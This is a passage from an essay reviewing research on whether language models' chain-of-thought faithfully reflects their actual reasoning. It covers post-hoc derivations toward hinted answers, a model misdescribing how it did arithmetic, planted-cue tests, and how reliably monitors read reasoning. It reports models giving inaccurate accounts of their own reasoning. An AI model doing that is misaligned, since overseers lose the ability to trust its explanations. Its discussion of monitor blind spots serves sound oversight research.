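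The most direct contradictions between a model's stated reasoning and its internal trace come from work by Lindsey and colleagues, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In one example, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that seemed to calculate an intermediate value of 0.8 and then arrive at 4. An analysis of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to the hinted answer.

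In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done this, it described the ordinary method of adding digits and carrying the one. Researchers can use cases like these to identify exactly which part of an account is wrong, but they can't estimate from individual examples how often models misdescribe their reasoning.

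### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Many planted-cue studies call reasoning unfaithful if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network computes many things in parallel, so any readable account must leave something out. The cue may also act through the reasoning. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to consider a new argument that changes its answer. The reasoning could describe that argument accurately without mentioning the professor.

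In a 2025 preprint, Zaman and Srivastava tested this objection on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hints were a professor's suggestion, a metadata tag that gave an answer, and black squares that marked one of the options. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful for every model, task and type of hint. They then ran other tests on the cases that failed this standard.

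One test replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. With the professor's hint, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for the smallest model and generally in under 20% for the other two. Another test trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time, and counted the reasoning as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer. At least half of the smallest model's testable cases passed, but far fewer of Gemma's did. This second test is lenient, since one influential step is enough to pass. Both tests measure whether the reasoning is connected to the answer, but not whether what it states is true.

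Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They generated 128 responses per question, kept those that gave the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 such responses would mention the hint. With the professor's suggestion, that chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other hints, extra attempts made little difference. They interpret the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

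That interpretation seems too generous. If a model sometimes mentions the hint, more attempts make at least one mention more likely. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would score 0.89 with 16 attempts. An applicant who is refused a loan receives one explanation, so the relevant rate would be 13%.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which the hint can affect the answer:

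$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ and $x_h$ are the prompts without and with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the reasoning the model wrote for each. The earlier table of two invented loan models has the numbers needed for this calculation. The reviewer's note has a direct effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.70 in model A, and a direct effect of 0.70 and an indirect effect of 0.10 in model B.

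For the professor's hint, every indirect effect was clearly above zero, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for the metadata tag, while the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. The unmentioned hints therefore changed the reasoning in ways that affected the answer, so the answer was not fully settled before the reasoning began.

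An indirect effect still does not show that the stated reasons are accurate. Suppose the reviewer's note leads the loan model to write about the missed repayments, and that text leads it to refuse the loan. The note might have led the model to consider a real problem it would otherwise have overlooked, or to write whatever would justify a refusal. The indirect effect could be equally large in both cases.

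A researcher could test whether the refusal depended on the repayments by keeping the note, giving the applicant a clean repayment history, and having the model reason again. If the model approves the loan, the refusal depended on the repayments, and its stated reasoning was accurate but incomplete. If the model still refuses but cites the applicant's income instead, the repayments were a justification it could replace with another.

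The fifth premise, that a mismatch shows the stated reasoning is inaccurate, therefore needs a qualification. A false attribution shows that the text is wrong about what mattered, provided the researcher has ruled out redundant evidence. An omission shows only that the text is incomplete, unless the text is presented as a full account. A "RELIED ON" line is presented that way, and so is a statement that nothing else affected the decision, but an ordinary paragraph of reasoning may not be.

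Barez and colleagues would still count many omissions as unfaithful, because their definition of faithfulness includes completeness. They also require that the reasoning steps matter, that the conclusion depends on them, and that the reasoning is sound. Completeness means disclosing the critical causes of the answer, not every internal computation. This largely answers the point about parallel processing, because a planted cue that changes the answer is a critical cause, and the model could mention it in one sentence.

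In their much shorter explicit reply to Zaman and Srivastava, they accept that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount is still dangerous. That is a reasonable attitude to risk, but it doesn't settle whether a particular omission is unfaithful.

The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava accept that planted-cue tests usefully measure whether models report a known influence, and they do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues still consider reasoning text useful for communication and monitoring. A bank does not need to resolve the dispute, because it must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal whichever definition is used.

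Barez and colleagues argue that this standard is not too strict for a model, even though people also leave out influences when they explain themselves. They say that in critical fields we can check people's reasons against documents and other evidence, while people often accept a model's reasoning without such checks. They add that training can teach models to hide their objectives, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal states in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

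### Faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring

Li and colleagues use two small case studies to argue that a monitor's success or failure is not evidence of whether the reasoning it read was faithful.

In the first, an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer sometimes changed the model's choice. A GPT-5.4 monitor that saw the question, the correct answer, the reasoning and the model's final answer correctly classified every choice as changed or unchanged, but there were only 22 cases, 11 of each. The changed choices always matched the expert's answer and the unchanged ones were always correct, so a rule based only on the final answer also got all 22 right, and the monitor may not have needed the reasoning. A harder test would include cases where the model chose the expert's answer but would have done so anyway, as Zhou and colleagues did with users' suggestions.

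In a similarly small set, about 73% of the reasoning mentioned the expert. Li and colleagues tried seven times to find a compact mechanism inside the network for the expert's influence and failed each time, so they could not check whether those mentions matched how the expert cue had affected the model.

In the second study, on software vulnerabilities, a jury of three language models was given the code, a model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer. It correctly graded 42% of 59 analyses by one model, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Among analyses from three models, it identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. A human expert given the same information agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the jury failed to use information that was usable.

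The loan model's reasoning could likewise name every piece of evidence that influenced its decision, and a monitor might still accept a bad argument about the repayment history. Another monitor could ignore the reasoning and flag every refusal that follows a reviewer's recommendation. It would catch the refusals that the recommendation caused, but it would also flag those the model would have made without it.
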